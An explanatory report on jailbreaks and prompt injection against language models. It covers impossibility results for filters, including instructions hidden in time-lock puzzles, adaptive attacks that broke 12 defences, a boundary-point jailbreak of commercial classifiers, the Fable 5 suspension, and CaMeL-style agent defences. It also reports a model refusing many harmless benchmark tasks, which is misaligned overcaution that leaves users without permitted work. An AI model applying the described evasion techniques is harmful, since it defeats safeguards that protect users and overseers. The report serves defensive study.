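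Suppose testers have 1,000 queries. The tenth most dangerous has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing the forbidden answer, and the most dangerous has a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance, so the exponent shrinks by a third from one to the other. The method assumes that the exponent will shrink by another third each time the number of queries increases tenfold. The most dangerous of 10,000 queries should then have about a 0.2% chance of producing the answer, and the most dangerous of 100,000 should have about a 1.7% chance.

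The researchers convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). They fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. The fit relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, which shows that the top of many distributions follows such a line.

They tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of each before safety training, using queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the most dangerous ones.

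With a margin of error of a factor of ten, a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. But even a rough forecast can warn a developer that a model that passes its tests is still likely to fail in use. Most of the experiments also measured only the probability that the model would produce one specific sentence of instructions, so they missed correct answers that were worded differently. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for key words. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the most dangerous query would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

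Total risk can be high even when no single query is very dangerous. If people send 100,000 queries and each has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

Jones and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of at most about 1,000. They note that deployed models process billions of queries a day, so a forecast for real use would have to extrapolate much further. They also assume that queries in testing and in use come from the same distribution, and they leave out attackers who adapt their queries to the model.

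### Random draws and chosen inputs

The rule of three also assumes that test inputs are drawn at random, but an attacker can search for the worst input. Suppose one input in ten million makes a model give a forbidden answer every time. A random test of 3,000 inputs has a 0.03% chance of including it. The test will correctly show that the average failure rate is very low, but an attacker who finds that input will succeed on every attempt and can share it with others.

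Even simple feedback helps an attacker. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) compared attackers who chose known jailbreaks at random with attackers who learned from earlier attempts which ones to use. After the 60 most effective jailbreaks were removed, random choice succeeded about 20% of the time across 15 models, while three learning methods still succeeded about 50% of the time.

Testers can also search for the worst input, but the result doesn't show how often ordinary users will have problems. Jones and colleagues warn that a search may find failures too rare to occur in practice. The search may also miss important failures by covering the wrong inputs.

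Beetham and colleagues proved that an attacker's search also improves with more computing power. Three sets of theoretical results limit how far developers can escape this problem by training a model that has no such weakness or by building a filter that catches every attack. None of these results establishes what resources an attack would take in practice.

### Impossibility results

#### Behaviours that training leaves possible

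Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

> model = α × bad source + (1 − α) × good source

Safety training makes α small, but they assume that it stays above zero. They also assume that the sources remain distinguishable, meaning that each new sentence from the bad source is, on average, noticeably more probable under that source than under the good one. They prove that, under these assumptions, some prompt can make the model behave almost exactly like the bad source, however small α is. The probability of bad behaviour increases with the length of the prompt.

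The proof is similar to updating odds on new evidence. Suppose the odds that the model will draw on its bad source start at one to a million, and each sentence of the prompt is ten times as likely to come from that source. After six sentences the odds are even, and after eight they are 100 to one. With further assumptions, the result also covers models with a protective system prompt and attacks spread over many short messages.

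Wolf and colleagues constructed such prompts for open Llama models, so the result has some practical support. But the theorem doesn't show how much work an attacker would need to find a prompt for a commercial model. If α is small enough or the sources are similar enough, the required prompt may be too long for the model's context window. A classifier might also detect a long passage of badly behaved text. The theorem doesn't apply to behaviour that training has removed completely.

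#### Filters that judge meaning

*LLM Censorship* (2023), by Glukhov and colleagues, argues that if a model can follow instructions well, no filter can reliably block its output based on meaning. A user could tell the model to answer in a code that the filter can't interpret.

For some outputs, whether the meaning is forbidden is undecidable, so no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. No program can determine, for every other program, whether it will ever perform a particular action. Language models can write programs, so a filter may face the same problem. An attacker can also combine several permitted answers into a forbidden one, much as the GTG-1002 group did. *LLM Censorship* calls this mosaic prompting.

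A filter can be right about nearly all the text that people send, even though undecidability rules out one that is right about every possible text. It can also block anything it can't interpret, though this produces more false positives. An attacker who uses a code needs the model to write accurately in it, and Cunningham and colleagues found that such disguises made Claude's answers much less accurate. *LLM Censorship* recommends treating the problem as a computer security problem and adapting that field's methods for controlling risk.

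#### Filters weaker than the model

Developers want filters that use much less compute than the model they protect. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models, no such filter can catch every harmful prompt.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a long series of calculations to solve. An attacker hides a harmful instruction in the puzzle, then hides the puzzle in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has enough computing time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in its shorter time, so it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

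This result assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure, that harmless prompts are varied enough to conceal the puzzles, and that the filter has no access to the model's internals. Ball and colleagues also prove that a model can produce harmful answers that no efficient output filter can distinguish from safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. This second result applies when harmfulness is hard to determine, as it might be for a complex business plan with harmful consequences.

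Ball and colleagues designed their models for the proofs and concede that the behaviour may be contrived. The proofs don't show that a commercial model would solve a hidden puzzle and obey it, or how much effort an attacker would need to make it do so. Ball and colleagues reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial before someone exploited them. They cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, in which an attacker used a flaw that had seemed theoretical to steal more than $60 million.

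The results also leave room for filters that use the model's internal state, such as the linear probe in Anthropic's 2026 classifiers.

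## Why defences that pass their tests are still broken

Developers usually test a defence against attacks that already exist, but attackers can later study the defence and write new attacks to get past it. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tuned attacks against each of 12 recent defences. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

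The researchers came from universities and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies rely on defences of this kind, and one of the 12 was a Google product, so the researchers had no obvious interest in making defences look weak.

### How the researchers attacked 12 defences

Nasr and colleagues chose the 12 defences to cover a wide range of techniques, from a few extra lines in the prompt to retraining the model. Some protect against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection.

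All the attacks followed the same cycle. The attacker writes several candidate attacks, scores how close each one comes to the goal, keeps the best and uses the results to write the next batch. The study used four families of attack:

- **Gradient methods** use the model's weights to calculate which changes to the text would make the wanted output more likely. Text can change only by whole tokens, so the calculation is often a poor guide, and the researchers consider current methods of this kind unreliable.
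- **Reinforcement learning** trains one language model to attack another. The attacking model proposes attacks, and training makes it more likely to write the kinds that score well.
- **Search** keeps a pool of attacks and has a language model vary the best ones. It needs no access to the target's weights.
- **Human red teaming** relies on people to improve attacks by trial and error. The researchers ran an online contest with more than 500 participants.

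For each defence, the researchers picked the attack they expected to work best instead of running every method. They checked the successful attacks by hand, because attacks can also fool automated judges.

| Type of defence | Name | Protects against | Success of the automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Prompt injection | Above 95% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt injection | Above 95% |
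| Prompting | RPO | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Prompt injection | Every case tested |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Prompt injection | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Prompt injection | Above 90% |
| Filtering | PIGuard | Prompt injection | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Prompt injection | Every case tested |
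| Secret knowledge | MELON | Prompt injection | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

The defences Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching held attack success to as little as 1% on a benchmark's fixed list of attacks. MetaSecAlign reported 2% on the same benchmark.

Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks, probably because researchers had developed these defences against attacks similar to those in the benchmarks.

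People also found attacks that the programs missed. On a selected group of scenarios, the search attack succeeded in 69%, while the contestants together succeeded in all of them. Hundreds of people have many more chances than one program, so this doesn't mean that a typical contestant would beat the program. But a defence that survives a good automated attack may still fail against a large group of people.

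In earlier research on image recognition, simple programs fooled models far more reliably than people could, so a strong attack program was a good test of a defence. Testers of language models still have no automated attack they can trust in the same way.

### One failure of each type

Some defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks off part of the context so that the model can tell trusted text from the rest, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Both assume that an injection works by distracting the model from the user's task, so they emphasise that task. But many successful attacks presented the malicious action as a step that the task required, which gave a model focused on the task a reason to carry it out. Contestants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. The kinds of attack that worked against these defences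 did not differ measurably from those that worked without them.

StruQ and MetaSecAlign train a model on examples of injection so that it learns to ignore instructions in outside text. The model learned to resist the attacks in its training data, but the reinforcement-learning attacker usually got past it by writing text that imitated the developer's own instructions more closely than those attacks did.

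Research on image models had found the same thing years earlier. Training against a fixed set of attacks gave little protection against new ones. Training worked better when it kept generating new attacks against the current version of the model. OpenAI's GPT-Red, in which attacker and defender improve together, is closer to the second approach, so StruQ's failure is weak evidence about how well GPT-Red works.

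**Filtering.** A filter has to judge text, often without knowing what the user asked for. Many of the injections that got through looked like routine office notes about company procedure. A filter strict enough to block them would also block many genuine notes, and the filters in the study already had more false positives than the other defences. The search attack received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, an advantage most real attackers lack. Contestants still produced 123 successful injections in the strictest setting. Nasr and colleagues recommend keeping filters as one part of a defence, since they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks.

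Some defences rely on the attacker not knowing about a hidden check. MELON, for example, runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the documents and tool results. If the agent tries to take the same action in both runs, the user's request can't be the cause, so the instruction must have come from the documents or tool results.

An attacker who knows this can write an injection that takes effect only in the normal run, for example by including separate directions for a system that is writing a summary. The search attack found this strategy quickly once the researchers gave it a description of MELON. Even without the description, it found such injections by chance often enough to reach a 76% success rate. Keeping the design secret therefore gave much less protection than MELON's designers had assumed.

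### What the study leaves open

The researchers selected the 12 defences for variety, so we can't estimate from their 12 failures what share of all defences would fail. Most of the 12 were research prototypes or freely available filters rather than the private systems that guard the leading commercial models.

They also evaluated each defence in isolation, whereas commercial products usually combine several. If an attack had an independent 90% chance of getting past each of three layers, it would get past all three 73% of the time. The true figure could be much lower, because an attack written to fool a filter may be worse at persuading the model behind it. Nasr and colleagues say that their attacks still worked against several guardrails combined, but the success rates in the table come from single defences.

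The study gave attackers large computing budgets because it was designed to test whether they could break a defence at all. This is normal in computer security, where a good defence should hold against someone who knows how it works and has time to try. A company deciding whether to release a product also needs to know how much effort an attack would take, such as an afternoon or a year of work, and the study wasn't designed to measure that.

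The attack success rates can't be used to rank the defences. The researchers kept each defence's original way of testing where they could, so the rates come from different tasks with different definitions of success. For example, the rate against MELON (76%) is lower than the rate against RPO (98%), but this doesn't show that MELON is stronger.

### An automated attack on two commercial classifiers

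In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published an attack on two private systems in commercial use and reported its costs. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) tested the attack on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and on the classifier that checks users' input to OpenAI's GPT-5, using questions about biological misuse.

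The attacker in this test learns only whether the system blocked each request, with no confidence score or explanation. This is far less information than the search attack had in the study of 12 defences. Most earlier automated attacks fail under these conditions because, when the system blocks every attempt, the attacker can't tell which one came closest to succeeding. The new method can make progress from these yes-or-no answers alone.

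The program's search produced a piece of text that stopped the classifier from recognising a harmful question. The text also worked on questions the program had not used in the search, which made it a universal jailbreak.

| System | Queries used | Cost of queries | Average score | Best score in 50 attempts per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 660,000 | About $330 | 25.5% | 39.9% |
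| Same attack with simple follow-up prompting | Same search | Same search | 68% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5's input classifier | 800,000 | About $210 | 75.6% | 94.3% |

The score measures the share of specific technical details on a checklist that appeared in the answers. It was 0% for both systems without the attack. The paper's averages include only attempts that produced some output, so a score of 75.6% doesn't mean that three quarters of attempts succeeded. The questions also differed between the two systems, so the scores don't show that Anthropic's classifiers were stronger than OpenAI's.

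People had found these classifiers very hard to break. Anthropic had opened a version of them to public attack, and participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Four people got answers to all eight target questions, but only one of them had a fully universal jailbreak. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes the new attack as the first fully automated one to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers, and Anthropic confirmed that it knew of no other.

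But the $330 covers only the queries. UK AISI spent months developing the method, and an experienced researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the Institute's help. Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly to stop less skilled attackers with less time and fewer queries. The attack also works only against the classifier. Getting past the main model's own refusals, which the researchers considered easier, took a separate jailbreak written by a person.

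Attacks also take less work to develop after the first success, because other people can copy a method without repeating the research. For this reason, UK AISI withheld some details of the algorithm and didn't publish the attack text or code. It told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publication, and both reproduced it and began work on specific countermeasures.

Blocking one attack text would not solve the problem, because the program can search for another. Davies and colleagues think better classifiers could make the search slower and more complicated, but that a defence that checks one exchange at a time probably can't prevent it.

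### Monitoring across requests

The same attack is much easier to notice across hundreds of thousands of requests. UK AISI ran it on accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. On an ordinary account, the repeated blocks would probably have led to a ban long before the search finished. UK AISI therefore recommends batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many requests.

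Suppose the attacker divides the 660,000 queries equally among 1,000 accounts to avoid attention, and the classifier blocks a tenth of them. Each account sends 660 queries and has 66 blocked. Anthropic's newest design blocked about 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so an ordinary user sending 660 queries would have one blocked about a third of the time. Each of the attacker's accounts would still stand out, and the company might also notice that all 1,000 were sending similar text.

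An attacker can try millions of attacks against an open-weight model on their own computer without anyone else knowing. A private classifier runs only on the company's service, where the company can see every attempt, so an attacker can't easily practise on it in secret.

Monitoring is less effective once the attacker has a finished jailbreak. Someone who buys or copies it may need only a few requests, and the classifier doesn't flag them. The company then has to recognise the attack text itself, connect the requests to an earlier search for a jailbreak, or notice harm in the answers afterwards. The company may find the problem only after the user has the information. Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 espionage group because its activity was persistent, but by then the group had broken into some organisations.

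This kind of monitoring also requires companies to keep records of what customers write. Anthropic made 30-day retention of customer data a condition of using Fable 5 so that it could investigate jailbreaks, and acknowledged that the policy had real downsides with customers. Davies and colleagues compare this kind of monitoring to ordinary cybersecurity, where defenders expect some attacks to get through and combine several sources of evidence to limit the damage.

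### The Claude Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic used this combination of classifiers and monitoring for Claude Fable 5, which it tested before release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the model's safeguards, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak.

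SC Media reports that participants in a public bug bounty made about 100,000 attempts in an estimated 1,000 hours and found two jailbreaks, each for a specific task. It also reports a separate automated test in which the attacker could continue for 400 turns and go back to an earlier point whenever the model blocked it. The attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% against Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said that most tasks in this test were simple and that it had seen no successful jailbreak on more complex, realistic tasks.

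These were serious adaptive tests, but their results did not rule out further jailbreaks. If we treat each hour of the bounty as one trial, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about three universal jailbreaks per 1,000 hours of similar work. Anthropic said at launch that someone would probably find one eventually. It aimed to make universal jailbreaks hard to develop, keep other jailbreaks narrow, and use monitoring to catch successful attacks quickly.

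On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave a small group of trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anyone who completely removed Fable 5's safeguards would therefore have the hacking abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. Soon after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed them, according to SecurityWeek.

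Researchers at Amazon were also testing Fable 5 that week. They found what they considered a jailbreak and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding to White House officials on June 11 during a call about something else. They encouraged him to speak to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

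On June 12, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That evening the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model without government approval. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

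Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by the following Tuesday. Over the next two weeks, the company reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon and trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. On June 26, the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on July 1. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the settlement a fragile truce.

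### The dispute over Amazon's findings

Katie Moussouris, the security expert who founded Luta Security, gives the most detailed independent account of Amazon's report in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She writes that the researchers gave several models open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to review the code for security problems, but complied when they asked it to fix the code. They then used several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that tested the repairs.

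Anthropic adds that in one case the model also wrote code showing how someone could exploit a flaw.

Government officials believed the technique gave people access to dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites sources who say Amazon's report described access to parts of the Mythos model that threatened national security. An official said other companies' models didn't pose the same threat because they hadn't reached Mythos's level. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of overconfidence and said the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

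*‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) gives the strongest technical reason for concern. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could ask for a fix to learn where a program is vulnerable.

Anthropic replied that the technique gave attackers nothing new. It tested other models on the same code and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, could write the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but others could repeat the comparison if they had Amazon's report.

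Moussouris agreed with Anthropic's assessment. She called the requests ordinary defensive work and said any attempt to block them would make the model worse at defence. Anthropic chose her to review the report, which is a reason for some caution, but Willison (2026) quotes an Atlantic article in which she said the company wasn't paying her. She also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order.

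About 100 security professionals, including people from Google, Nvidia and other large companies, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They conceded that Mythos-class models were good at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but argued that other models could do this too. The letter is useful evidence about what other models can do, but weaker evidence about Amazon's technique, because Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had signed without reading the report and that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read it.

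CAISI, the government's testing body, also examined the safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new versions and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department too, so this assessment would carry considerable weight if CAISI published it itself.

The evidence favours Anthropic on the specific flaws in the report, but it is less conclusive about how much more the technique could have exposed. Both Moussouris and Anthropic describe tests on flaws that were already known or had been planted by the researchers. Mythos is unusual because it can find unknown flaws in well-studied software and combine several of them into an attack. A comparison on simple, known flaws can't show whether the same kind of request would have brought out more of this ability on harder code. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to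 Mythos, and its critics have not published a demonstration to the contrary.

The order is also poor evidence of how serious the jailbreak was, because officials had other concerns. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, lists fears of unauthorised Chinese access among the reported reasons. The Washington Post, as summarised by Herrera and Nolan, reported that the National Security Agency had pushed for emergency export controls before Anthropic released Fable 5. Officials were also unhappy that Anthropic had given about 50 more organisations access to Mythos. Anthropic had already fallen out with the administration over military use of its models.

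People still disagree about the warning Anthropic received. An official told Axios the administration had spent hours early on June 12 trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the deadline came with no details of the threat. Another source close to the company said the government had known about the planned release and raised no objection.

### Why the tests had not settled the matter

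Amazon's finding is consistent with the results of the tests before release. Testers had looked mainly for universal jailbreaks and found none, but they had already found two narrow ones, so another narrow one was to be expected. The tests could support a claim that jailbreaks of Fable 5 were rare and mostly limited, but not that nobody would get past the safeguards.

According to press accounts, officials wanted the second kind of assurance and insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts told Herrera and Nolan that every current model is open to some form of jailbreak and that no technical fix is known. The theoretical limits on filters support their view. Anthropic argued that holding every company to the officials' standard would essentially stop the release of new leading models.

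The tests also depended on a line between harmful and harmless requests, and Amazon's technique fell close to that line. A request to repair code is normally harmless, and the answer helps the person who maintains the program. But an attacker with a copy of the same code can use the answer to attack anyone who hasn't installed the repair. The two requests may be identical, so the classifier can't distinguish them from the text alone. Someone has to decide how much help to attackers is acceptable in order to help defenders, and including more attacks in a test doesn't inform that decision.

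Anthropic trained the new classifier to be more cautious. It works against the reported technique, which seems to contradict Moussouris's view that nobody could meaningfully fix the problem, but the extra false positives support her prediction that a fix would harm defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she complains that defenders now get answers from Opus 4.8 when they trigger the safeguards, while attackers can use foreign and open-weight models. Anthropic hasn't said how many more harmless requests the classifier blocks, so it is hard to judge whether the added protection justifies blocking them.

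After the episode, Anthropic promised to give government partners earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards. It opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks and began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared way to grade them, which led to its draft severity scale. Earlier access may help testers find more flaws before release. But US government testers had already helped attack Fable 5's safeguards before June 9, and they and Anthropic still had not agreed which kinds of jailbreak would justify withdrawing a model.

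## Technical limits on what a deceived system can do

Safety training and classifiers protect a system only if a model responds correctly to an attack. Ordinary software can limit the damage when the model fails to do so. For example, an agent with no tool for sending email can't send one, whatever an attacker writes. David C advises designers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards, which are fixed rules that software applies regardless of what the model has read.

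### Privileges that drop with the source

The simplest technical limit is a rule that a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. The rule comes from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Software removes any tools that the writer would not be allowed to use, whether or not the text contains an attack. Those tools have to stay unavailable while the text, or anything derived from it, remains in the context.

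A milder rule lets the agent keep its tools until a dangerous combination arises. Under the "toxic flow" rule in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), an agent may read any file, but software blocks its outgoing email once both untrusted text and sensitive data have entered its context. Planted text caused the agent to leak data in none of five trials with this rule, compared with all five when the only defence was a prompt telling the model not to leak anything. Five trials are very few, but the rule's success did not depend on the model resisting the attack.

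Both rules prevent some useful work. For example, a user may want an assistant to send a file to an address in someone else's message, which requires the assistant to both read untrusted text and use a powerful tool.

### How CaMeL handles one request

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, makes such tasks possible by dividing the work between two models. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. Suppose an attacker has added text to those notes.

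The first model, the planner, reads the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which fixes the steps before anything opens the notes:

| Step | What carries it out | What the attacker's text could change |
|---|---|---|
| Find the meeting notes | A search tool | Nothing |
| Extract the document's name | A model without tools | The name |
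| Extract Bob's address | A model without tools | The address |
| Fetch the document | A file tool | Which document it fetches |
| Send the document | An email tool, after a rule check | The recipient and the document, unless a rule stops it |

The second model reads the notes but has no tools. The program stores that model's answers without showing them to the planner. If the attacker's text is an order to delete the user's files, no files are deleted, because the plan contains no deletion and the second model can't add one.

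Willison (2023) had already proposed this division in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. The CaMeL researchers pointed out that the planted text can still make the second model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the program will then send the document to the attacker without departing from the plan.

CaMeL closes the gap with labels that record where each piece of data came from and who may read it. The software running the program also tracks which values depend on which others. Bob's supposed address came from the notes, so the software treats it as untrusted. Before sending the email, the software checks a rule that allows only trusted recipients. It sends the email if the user's policy already lists the address, and otherwise it can stop and ask the user.

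That rule would not catch an attacker who changed the document's name so that the real Bob received a salary file. A second rule would have to check whether Bob may read the document. The fixed plan blocks unplanned actions automatically, but the data inside a planned action is protected only if someone has written the right rule.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 harmless tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and messaging software. Its attacks plant text in the material that the agent's tools return. The CaMeL defense stops nearly all of these attacks, but agents using it complete fewer tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, and that the agent completed 29 of the 97 harmless tasks with CaMeL and 59 with the competing system. The competing system's designers had to adapt CaMeL's code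 to run the comparison, which may have affected the result.

CaMeL also did well against attacks that adapted to the defence. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models and found CaMeL the most effective overall, but on four of the models CaMeL reduced task completion more than any other defence. Two newer defences, Progent and ROPE, lowered task completion by at most seven percentage points. Progent limits an agent's tool calls to those that fit the user's request. ROPE accepts a sensitive value, such as the recipient of a payment, only if it can trace the value back to the user. Members of the *AutoDojo* team designed ROPE, so an independent comparison would be useful.

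More capable models seem to lose less performance when they work under CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo in which one agent delegates work to several specialists, each with its own CaMeL protection. The tests used no rules about data, so the results show the effect of the fixed plans alone.

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | Attack success with CaMeL | Harmless tasks completed without CaMeL | Harmless tasks completed with CaMeL |
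|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the other 45, CaMeL reduced the model's completion rate only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

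GPT-5.5 resisted every AgentDojo attack even without CaMeL, so the benchmark can measure how much CaMeL hinders this model but not how much protection it adds. Its attacks are also weaker than those a determined attacker could devise. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-Red consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences. For a strong model, the case for CaMeL therefore rests more on its guarantee about the plan than on its benchmark score.

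Most of the lost tasks failed because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step after reading a result, but CaMeL can take only the steps that its planner anticipated. The planner's program also has to process each tool's reply before the planner knows the reply's format, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add descriptions of these formats to get reasonable results.

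For some requests, an agent cannot plan its actions in advance. If a user asks it to do everything on an online to-do list, the actions depend on the list's contents. These requests are also the most exposed to attack. When Ma and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini without a defence, the benchmark's standard attack succeeded 87.5% of the time on such tasks, compared with at most 63.9% when the user had named the action.

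*ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL is also significantly slower than defences that only filter text or change the prompt, because the model has to write a long program for each task.

### Gaps in CaMeL's protection

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when one protected agent gives instructions to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three such agents and asked it to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. They planted an instruction in the applicant database. The database agent and the coordinating agent both followed their plans, but the coordinator copied the summary into its request to the third agent. The third agent's planner treated the whole request as trusted and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

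The researchers fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, and by keeping the labels attached when data moves between them. After the fix, no attack in their benchmark succeeded, but GPT-5.5's completion rate fell further, from 73.2% to 66.0%. One of CaMeL's original designers worked on the study, which makes its criticism of the system more credible.

The labels can be wrong. Suppose a program starts with "urgent" set to "no" and changes it to "yes" if an email mentions a deadline. If the email doesn't mention one, the program never changes the value, so the value may keep its trusted label. But it still depends on what the sender wrote, and it reveals that the email mentions no deadline. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), by Garby, Gordon and Sands, identifies this kind of flaw in CaMeL's tracking, as Peters-Gill and colleagues explain. The paper also reports that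 CaMeL could leak information by retrying after a rule had blocked an action.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) objects that CaMeL's rules are "temporally local", meaning they apply at a particular moment rather than to the whole task. A rule may approve each of 20 payments without checking their total.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder still to protect. A rule can distinguish a tool that sends email from one that reads a calendar, but a mouse click might log the user in or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program covering everything the screen was likely to show. These programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branching points, compared with 52 and four for AgentDojo tasks. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on a benchmark of realistic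 computer tasks.

An attacker could still influence which branch the program took. For example, the plan might reasonably include closing a cookie notice. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as one, so the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. The click was part of the plan, but the model reading the screen had mistaken the advertisement for a cookie notice.

### Six design patterns

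CaMeL is one of a wider set of designs. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, argue that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six ways to work towards this, each of which makes the agent less flexible.

| Pattern | What it forbids | Work it rules out or makes harder |
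|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model can't see the results of the actions it chooses from a fixed list | Anything that requires reading a result, such as sorting files by content |
| Plan-then-execute | Tool results can't add actions to the plan | Tasks whose next step depends on the last result |
| Map-reduce | A model reading one document can't affect how the system processes the others | Tasks that can't be split into separate documents and restricted answers |
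| Dual LLM | The model with tools can't read untrusted text | Tasks in which the planner must understand that text to choose an action |
| Code-then-execute | Untrusted text can't change the program, as in CaMeL | Tasks whose steps the model can't write down in advance |
| Context minimisation | The user's original words can't influence the final reply | Replies that depend on details lost when the system discards those words |

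The right pattern depends on the product. Map-reduce works well for the recruiter with the doctored CV. A separate model reads each CV and returns only a score or fixed facts, such as years of experience. A hidden line can still raise the candidate's own score, but it can't lower anyone else's or make the system send an email. Context minimisation is more useful for the car seller's chatbot. The model turns the customer's message into a database query, and the software deletes the message before the model writes the quote, so the customer's plea for a discount is no longer in the model's context.

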